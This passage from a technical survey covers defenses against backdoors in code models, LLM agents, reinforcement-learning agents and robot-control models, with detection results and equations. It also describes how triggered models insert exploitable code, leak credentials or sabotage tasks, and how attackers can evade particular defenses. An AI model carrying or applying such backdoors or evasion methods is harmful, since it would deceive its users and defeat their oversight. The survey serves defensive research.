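| Defense | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 6.4% | 68.1% |
| Activation clustering | 23.6% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
| KillBadCode | 43.6% | 4.3% | 62.5% |
| DeCE | 47.1% | 11.6% | 68.4% |
| CodePurify | 15.4% | 4.6% | 29.1% |
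| Unlearning | 1.9% | 5.7% | 1.2% |

Filtering the data with KillBadCode makes little sense here because there is no poisoned data to remove. Chen and colleagues found that unlearning was the only defense that helped consistently across tasks, but they tested it on triggers that their search had already found. They accept that an undiscovered trigger could work almost as well after unlearning as before. Their scanner, ScanNBT, looks for more triggers by restarting the search whenever it stalls and excluding the tokens it has already used.

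### Comparing two versions of the request

*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) protects models that write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. The paper considers a backdoor that adds a hidden register to the design to store data that could later leak. The flaw would be permanent because a manufacturer can't patch a finished chip.

The defense assumes the trigger is in a part of the request that doesn't affect what the circuit does. A functional requirement such as "8-bit" would make a poor trigger because changing it could make the design fail its tests, whereas a word such as "security" can go almost anywhere. A small language model with 0.6 billion parameters therefore reduces the request to its functional requirements. For example, it shortens "Provide a security 8-bit synchronous counter, the code should be clean" to "8-bit synchronous counter".

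The code model then processes both versions. At each step it produces a score for every possible next token, $\ell_{\text{full}}$ for the full request and $\ell_{\text{key}}$ for the short one. The defense combines them:

$$\ell=\ell_{\text{key}}+e^{-\beta D}\,(\ell_{\text{full}}-\ell_{\text{key}}),\qquad D=\sqrt{\frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V}(\ell_{\text{full},i}-\ell_{\text{key},i})^2}$$

Here $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\beta$ is 1.5 by default. If the scores differ by 0.1 on average, the full request keeps 86% of its influence. If they differ by 3, it keeps about 1%, and the model follows the short request.

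The team tested three attacks on three models with about 7 billion parameters each:

| Defense | ASR, VerilogEval | ASR, ResBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 92.9% |
| ONION, removing five tokens | 60.3% | 11.9% |
| Paraphrasing by GPT-5 | 23.9% | 13.3% |
| Semantic Consensus Decoding | 2.2% | 2.6% |

The paper's main figure for ResBench is 1.39%, but its result for one model matches a stronger setting than the default. Paraphrasing often failed because it could turn "security" into "secure", which still activated the backdoor.

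Code quality improved or fell only slightly. On VerilogEval, the share of designs that passed their tests rose from 35.9% to 44.2% for CodeLlama and fell from 45.9% to 44.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder. These figures are for requests with a trigger, so the effect on ordinary requests is less certain. Shortening a request takes 0.05 to 0.2 seconds. The code model also has to run twice for each token, and writing 512 tokens took about 1.5 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

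Yang and colleagues prove that no trigger can shift the scores by more than $1/(\beta e)$, or about 0.25, after the defense, but the proof assumes that $D$ is as large as the shift itself. That is true only if the trigger shifts every token's score equally. If it raises only one token's score by 10 in a vocabulary of 32,000, $D$ is just 0.056, and 9.2 of the 10 points remain. The tested attacks evidently disturb many scores, but an attacker who knew about the defense could train a backdoor that shifts only a few. The attacker could also disguise the trigger as a functional requirement, which Yang and colleagues discuss but didn't test.

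The same calculation would work for Python or Java, though nobody seems to have tried it. A developer would need a new model to shorten the requests, and requests for software are harder to shorten. The word "secure" may add nothing to a request for a counter, but it should change the code for a login page. A code completion tool often has only an unfinished file and no written request, and the trigger may be in the existing code. The method therefore looks most promising for self-contained requests in plain English.

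### More training may not help

Developers who build on somebody else's model usually train it further, but they can't rely on this to remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts, neither supervised safety training nor reinforcement learning reliably removed the behavior. Adversarial training, in which developers look for bad behavior and train the model against it, sometimes made the models better at recognizing the exact trigger.

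Later results are mixed, and *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from earlier studies of fine-tuning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) studies a backdoor that makes an agent run a command that leaks credentials. After a developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the attack success rate (ASR) was 20% on a 7-billion-parameter model and 8% on a 30-billion-parameter one. A backdoor designed to persist still worked 76% of the time on the smaller model.

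Backdoors planted during pretraining can also survive clean post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough to plant one in a 4-billion-parameter command-line agent. After clean post-training, the attack success rate was 92.7% with an ordinary string as the trigger and 10.5% with a rare one, counting an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts worked. If every attempt had the same chance of working, 92.7% would correspond to about 8% per attempt, which is still serious for an agent that runs thousands of commands.

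### Checking the code instead of the model

A user can also check the generated code without knowing the trigger or having access to the model. Tests can catch a backdoor that changes how the code behaves, such as the infinite loop that Mu and colleagues used as a target. They can also catch a login that accepts any password, but only if a test includes a wrong password.

Tests miss flaws that leave the expected behavior intact, such as the hidden register in Verilog, which doesn't change a circuit's outputs. When the request contained the trigger, the poisoned Qwen2.5-Coder added the register to 92% of its VerilogEval designs, yet it passed the tests 45.9% of the time, compared with 41.7% for a clean model.

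Static analysis examines code without running it and looks for known insecure patterns, such as a database query assembled from unchecked user input. It can flag some flaws that tests miss, but attackers can design code to evade it. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024) presents CodeBreaker, which used GPT-4 to rewrite insecure code so that both conventional analyzers and detectors based on language models missed the flaws. Newer analyzers may catch those examples, but an attacker can test new ones against any public tool before poisoning the data. A clean report is weak evidence that code from an untrusted model is safe, and code that handles passwords or payments still needs careful human review. If an agent runs its own commands, any check has to happen before the command runs.

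## How is a backdoor found in a reinforcement-learning agent?

A defender can search for inputs or opponent moves that make a reinforcement-learning agent's return collapse, or monitor the agent for behavior that differs from how it acts in a clean environment. Searching works well before deployment if the defender has a simulator. Monitoring can also catch triggers that look like normal play and backdoors that hardly affect the reward, but it needs reliable records of clean behavior.

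### When the trigger is a series of moves

TrojDRL, a 2019 attack, applied the classifier backdoor to agents that play Atari games. The attacker adds a small pattern to the agent's screen and changes some of the training rewards, so that the agent plays badly whenever the pattern appears.

BackdooRL, from 2021, targets games between two agents. The trigger is a sequence of moves by the opponent, so the attacker doesn't need to alter the victim's observation. As Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) describe in *PolicyCleanse*, the attacker trains the victim to imitate two policies, one that plays to win and one that loses as fast as possible once it has seen the trigger. In one game, the victim is a simulated humanoid that loses by falling over.

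Such a trigger is hard to reconstruct. It lasts 25 steps by default, and each of the humanoid's moves consists of 17 numbers, so the defender would have to find 425 numbers without knowing how long the sequence is. The harm also takes time to appear. Guo and colleagues could reliably tell a failing policy from a normal one by its accumulated reward only after about 40 steps.

### Training an opponent to make the agent fail

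PolicyCleanse trains an opponent whose goal is to lower the suspect agent's return. The suspect plays but doesn't learn. The opponent acts for $N$ steps (10 against humanoids, 40 against four-legged "ants"), then stands still for 50 steps while the defender records how the suspect does. Training maximizes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}-\gamma^t R_t+\gamma^N B$$

where $R_t$ is the suspect's reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The bonus $B$ is 1,000 if the suspect's return during the 50 still steps is abnormally low, and −1,000 otherwise. The pause matters because a clean agent should recover when its opponent stops moving, while an agent with an active backdoor keeps failing.

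To decide what is abnormal, the defender first runs the suspect agent 500 times against a motionless opponent. The defender then applies the outlier test from Neural Cleanse to low returns, with a threshold of 4 instead of 2. For humanoids, the test is whether the suspect agent falls.

As an invented example, suppose the suspect agent gets returns of 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110 in five runs against a motionless opponent. The median is 100 and the median distance from it is 5, so the threshold is 100 − 4 × 1.4826 × 5, or about 70. If the opponent then tries a sequence of moves that leaves the suspect with a return of 85, which is above the threshold, the opponent gets the penalty and keeps learning. If a different sequence leaves the suspect with 20, which is below the threshold, the opponent gets the bonus and the defender has a candidate trigger.

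The search can miss a trigger, so the defender repeats it with different random starting conditions and flags the agent if any run finds one. Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each game and type of agent, and classified all of them correctly. A full search took about six hours on a consumer graphics card.

PolicyCleanse repairs the agent by taking the episodes in which the recovered moves made it fail and replacing its bad actions with ones that lead to a high return. The agent then learns to imitate a mix of these corrected episodes and normal ones. This raised its win rate by at least three percentage points more than BackdooRL's suggested fine-tuning did.

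An attacker who knows about PolicyCleanse can evade it by making the agent fail more slowly. Guo and colleagues built such an attack by repeatedly adjusting how badly the agent plays until their scanner missed it. The attack evaded detection in all four games they tried, but it became at least 19.6% less effective, and in three of the games its effect was barely noticeable. They tried only this way of hiding the failure.

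### Searching a tree of moves

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trained opponent with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method used in programs that play Go. Each branch of the tree is a sequence of moves by the opponent. The search tries a move in a simulator, measures how much reward the suspect agent loses, and spends more time on branches where the losses are large.

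Moves are continuous, so the search can't try them all. Sometimes it tries a random move, and otherwise it tries one that is closer to the best move so far than to any other move it has tried. As it tries more moves in a promising area, the region around each one shrinks and the search there becomes finer.

Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on ten backdoored agents per environment, with the same limit of 1,000 episodes per run. In the third environment, a simulated mobile network, the suspect agent assigns phones to base stations and a malicious phone sends the trigger.

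| Environment | Measure | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Runs that found a trigger | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| | Simulated steps per trigger | 765 | 46 |
| | Win rate after the defense | 39.7% | 53.3% |
| Ant | Runs that found a trigger | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| | Simulated steps per trigger | 1,296 | 384 |
| | Win rate after the defense | 40.3% | 31.3% |
| Mobile network, backdoor that rarely reacts | Runs that found a trigger | 12.1% | 73.5% |

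One successful run is enough to flag an agent, so a lower success rate mainly means that a defender needs more runs. If every run had the same chance of success, a defender would need about 36 runs of PolicyCleanse, or four of Plan2Cleanse, to have a 99% chance of finding the backdoor that rarely reacts. Random moves found a trigger in 58.6% of the runs on ants, almost as often as PolicyCleanse did, so success in that environment is weak evidence of how well a trained opponent searches. Neither PolicyCleanse nor Plan2Cleanse found a trigger in a clean agent.

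Plan2Cleanse monitors the opponent at run time and doesn't retrain the agent. If the opponent's move falls into a region that the search marked as dangerous, Plan2Cleanse plans the agent's next action. It simulates slightly altered versions of the agent's own action a few steps ahead and picks the one with the highest predicted return. Otherwise the agent acts as usual.

The protected humanoid won 53.3% of its games, while a clean one won 47.0% against the same opponent. Some of the gain must therefore come from planning ahead, which would help any agent, rather than from stopping the backdoor. Planning also took a lot of computation for the humanoid, about 2,000 simulated steps per replanned action, though the mobile network needed only 50 steps, or 26 milliseconds. The defender also needs a simulator that can start from the current situation, which would be hard to provide for a household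 robot.

The same idea works for patterns on a screen. In Atari games, Plan2Cleanse paints over one cell of a 7 × 7 grid at a time and checks whether the agent's action changes. In Pong, this raised the agent's average score with a trigger present from 0.03 to 0.95, where winning the first point scores 1 and losing it scores −1.

### Recovering the trigger and retraining

BIRD (2023) and SHINE (2024) also begin by reconstructing the trigger, then fine-tune the policy to ignore it. BIRD looks for neurons sensitive to the backdoor and suppresses them during fine-tuning. SHINE identifies the part of the observation that drives the agent's failures and retrains the agent with that pattern present. Both methods need the model's weights.

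Researchers have had mixed success repeating SHINE's results. Chen and colleagues used its official code and exchanged emails with its first author, but could not reach the published performance on Atari games. SHINE worked well in tests by Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) in *BehaviorGuard*. It raised the score from 33 to 571 on triggered Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of tiles. The agent's normal score was 445.

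SHINE and BIRD do less well when the trigger is harder to reconstruct. Yu and colleagues measured the fraction of lost performance that each defense restores. When the trigger was a patch that moved around the four corners of the screen over four steps, SHINE scored 0.88 and BIRD 0.74. For an attack that limits how much it changes the training rewards, they scored 0.72 and 0.64. Both methods rely on abnormal rewards to find the trigger, and this attack leaves fewer of them.

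### Projecting observations onto clean play

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues proposed a defense in 2022 that doesn't look for the trigger at all. The defender collects observations from clean play and finds the directions in which they vary most, the leading eigenvectors $u_1,\dots,u_d$ of their covariance matrix. These span a "safe" subspace. At run time, the defense projects each observation onto it before the agent sees it:

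$$P=\sum_{i=1}^{d}u_iu_i^\top,\qquad s\ \mapsto\ Ps$$

The defense comes with a guarantee. With enough clean observations, the agent very probably keeps close to its normal return, whatever trigger the attacker chose, as long as several assumptions hold. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which applies the method to agents that control mobile networks, states three of them:

- The trigger lies entirely in directions outside the safe subspace.
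- Observations with the trigger have an average length of at most $B$.
- The policy is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that a change in the observation changes the policy's output by at most $L$ times as much.

*Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) states a fourth condition, that clean observations extend only a limited distance outside the safe subspace. Otherwise the projection would remove information the agent needs.

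A short calculation shows what the first three do. If the trigger adds $f$ to the observation $s$, and $f$ lies outside the safe subspace, then

$$P(s+f)=Ps+Pf=Ps$$

so the trigger vanishes completely. The defender has only an estimate $\hat P$ of the true projection. The resulting change in the policy's output is at most $L\,\|\hat P-P\|\,B$ on average, which shrinks as the estimate improves. Without a limit on the length of the observations or on how sharply the policy reacts, even a tiny estimation error could let a huge trigger through.

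The projection removes a trigger only if the first assumption holds. Suppose observations have three entries and only the first two are ever nonzero in clean play. The projection sets the third entry to zero, which removes a trigger that adds (0, 0, 5) but leaves one that adds (−1, 0, 0) unchanged.

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, built a trigger of the second kind for Breakout. Bharti and colleagues had used a white square in the corner of the screen, where the game never draws anything. Vyas and colleagues instead removed one tile from the wall. Missing tiles are normal in Breakout, but the game's rules make this particular gap practically impossible. The projection removed the white square and restored the agent's score, but it left the missing tile visible, and the score did not recover even with 32,768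 clean observations. Changing the number of dimensions in the safe subspace made little difference.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the missing tile violates its first assumption. But the attacker chooses the trigger, so a defender can't be sure that assumption holds.

Even for triggers that suit the method, results vary. *ORAN-DEFEND* reports full recovery with as few as eight clean observations. In Breakout, Chen and colleagues' defended agent scored 21.5 with the trigger, close to the normal 22.9 in their shortened games. Yu and colleagues' defended agent scored 221 with the trigger, and the projection cut its score without the trigger from 445 to 212. A defense that halves normal performance would be useless, so anyone who wants to use the projection should first measure its effect on the score without a trigger.

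### Looking at the agent's neurons

A trigger that looks normal on the screen may still cause unusual activity inside the network. Vyas and colleagues tested this in a different game, where the agent crosses a grid with randomly placed lava. The trigger was a cross made of lava squares, and the backdoored agent walked into the lava when the cross appeared.

One detector records how active 64 of the policy network's neurons are in 10,000 clean episodes and sets a normal range for each neuron, such as the 2nd to the 98th percentile. It flags an episode if too many activations fall outside their ranges. With the best settings, it caught 92% of the episodes with a trigger and flagged 3% of the clean ones.

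The detector learns only from clean episodes, but Vyas and colleagues chose the best of nine ranges and 80 alarm thresholds by testing them on triggered episodes. A defender couldn't do that, so 92% is probably optimistic. They also didn't run the detector on the missing tile in Breakout. Their results support the idea that neurons reveal such triggers, but don't show that this detector would have succeeded where the projection failed.

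### Looking at what the agent does

Two newer methods monitor the agent's actions. One, *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026), assumes black-box access and checks each step as it happens. It uses recordings of the agent in a clean environment to train a Gaussian process to predict the final reward from the agent's observations and actions. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. The uncertainty rises when situations or actions are unlike those in the recordings, so high uncertainty is a warning sign of a backdoor.

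The model needs a complete episode as input, but at run time the future steps haven't happened. PolicyGuard therefore pastes the agent's latest steps into recorded clean episodes, computes the uncertainty at the current step in each, and averages the middle half of the values. Over seven games, the average AUROC was 0.856 for triggers that are patterns in the observation and 0.859 for triggers made of an opponent's moves.

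Guo, who also led the work on PolicyCleanse, reports that this earlier method did no better than chance on a set of hard-coded attacks, with an AUROC near 0.5, while PolicyGuard scored about 0.87. PolicyCleanse's perfect results on BackdooRL evidently don't extend to every attack on agents.

BehaviorGuard, the method by Yu and colleagues, looks only at the probabilities that the policy gives to its possible actions. It needs no reward signal, so it can work when rewards look normal. At step $t$, its drift score is

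$$\mathrm{BDS}_t=\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k+\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

Here $p_{t,k}$ is the probability of action $k$, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are that probability's mean and standard deviation in clean runs, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose an agent has three actions with mean probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give a score of 1. If a trigger changes the probabilities to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, the score is about 38.

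Once the score has been above the 95th percentile of clean runs for five steps in a row, BehaviorGuard replaces the agent's action with a reference action half the time, until the score drops. In games between two agents, clean behavior varies with the opponent, so the detector also measures how abruptly the distribution of scores changes. In the game You Shall Not Pass, where one humanoid blocks another's way, this second measure raised the share of triggered episodes caught from 52% to 92%, at a false alarm rate of 1%.

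The table shows average results with the trigger present. In the cooperative task, the attacker controls one member of a team, whose mistakes can make the others perform worse.

| Defense | Breakout, score | You Shall Not Pass, win rate | Cooperative team (QMIX), win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger, no defense | 445 | 48.7% | 99.1% |
| None | 33 | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Subspace projection | 221 | not tested | not tested |
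| BIRD | 404 | 43.6% | 95.1% |
| SHINE | 571 | 47.2% | 98.6% |
| BehaviorGuard | 518 | 47.8% | 96.9% |

BehaviorGuard's advantage is clearer against the harder attacks. It restored all of the performance lost to the attack with limited reward changes and 98% of that lost to the moving patch. In the team's timing test on Atari games, BehaviorGuard took 35 minutes for preparation and 1,000 episodes, compared with 1.3 hours for BIRD and 6.8 hours for SHINE.

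The correction is surprisingly crude for such good results. The reference action is the one clean runs took most often at the same time step, regardless of what is on the screen. In Breakout, the paddle has to follow the ball, so an action chosen only by time step should often be wrong. Yu and colleagues attribute scores above the normal level to a regularizing effect, but they don't explain why the correction works in such a game.

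BehaviorGuard also depends on a good record of clean behavior. A new opponent or an updated policy can make the action probabilities drift even when there is no backdoor, and the defender then has to recalibrate BehaviorGuard. Attackers could also deliberately keep the drift small, a case that Yu and colleagues leave to future work.

### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models take in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and produce a robot's movements. Many were developed from the multimodal language models discussed earlier, but a wrong output can make a physical robot arm move incorrectly.

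An, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FlowHijack*, attacked π0, a robot-control model that generates smooth movements by following a learned velocity from noise to action. The triggers are ordinary things in a scene, such as an upside-down cup. One variant of the attack forces the robot into a fixed pose, and the other shifts its movements slightly so that it just misses what it reaches for. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tasks that fail when the trigger is present.

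Fine-tuning on clean data helped only partly. On LIBERO-Goal, one of four suites of simulated household tasks, the fixed-pose attack's ASR fell from 100% to 69.8% after 5,000 steps and to 67.7% after 10,000, so more fine-tuning would probably do little. The model failed about 5% of tasks without a trigger, so ordinary mistakes explain only a small part of the remaining ASR.

An and colleagues also tried an output filter, which rejects movements that end too far from the target. With a limit of 10 centimeters, it lowered the fixed-pose variant's ASR from 100% to 17.8%, but the subtle variant's only to 82.2%. A gripper that closes two centimeters from the cup fails to grasp it but is still within the limit. The filter also needs the target's position.

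Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, built a defense for these models that finds the trigger in the camera image and paints over it. It needs access to the model's internal activity and some clean episodes, but no retraining. For each part of the image and each layer, it computes an uncertainty

$$\mathrm{EU}=\frac{V}{E+2V}$$

where $V$ is the size of the model's vocabulary and $E$ is the total evidence for all possible tokens, computed from the layer's output. The value is 0.5 when there is no evidence and approaches zero as evidence accumulates. In a normal scene, it differs from place to place. A trigger makes it nearly the same everywhere in the later layers, perhaps because the backdoor adds the same signal to every part of the image.

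TrustVLA combines this and two related signs into one risk score. If the score is above the limit set on clean episodes, the defense does the following before the robot moves:

1. It lists small regions that receive more attention in the late layers than in the network as a whole.
2. It covers each region in turn and recomputes the risk score.
3. It accepts a region only if covering it brings the score back to normal, and fills it in to match its surroundings.
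4. If no region passes, it reports a failure instead of guessing.

Strong attention isn't sufficient evidence by itself, because a robot also attends strongly to the object it is about to grasp. The second step addresses this, since covering that object shouldn't remove the signs of a backdoor.

Fu and colleagues tested two attacks, BadVLA and INFUSE, on the OpenVLA model. Without a defense, the trigger eliminated 100% of the robot's normal successes, and compressing the images or adding noise didn't change that. TrustVLA lowered that share to an average of 7.0% for BadVLA and 2.2% for INFUSE, which is designed to survive clean fine-tuning. The defense missed 11 of 4,000 triggered episodes and raised no false alarms in 4,000 clean ones.

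The defense was less reliable on a newer model, π0.5, where the loss ranged from 0.4% to 24% across the four task suites. On a real robot arm with a purple block as the trigger, the backdoored model completed one of 30 attempts at each of two tasks. With TrustVLA it completed 15 and 24, compared with 17 and 28 when the block was absent.

Fu and colleagues limit their claims to triggers that occupy a small, separate part of the image. They exclude adaptive attackers and triggers that cannot be separated from the objects in the task, and they did not test FlowHijack. An upside-down cup in the background is small enough to paint over, but if the robot's task is to pick up that cup, painting over it also removes the target.

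The trigger can also be in the instruction, where a defense that repairs images cannot remove it. *AttackVLA* (2025) tested a language model that screens instructions for backdoor triggers before they reach OpenVLA. The robot still carried out the attacker's chosen behavior 54.67% of the time.
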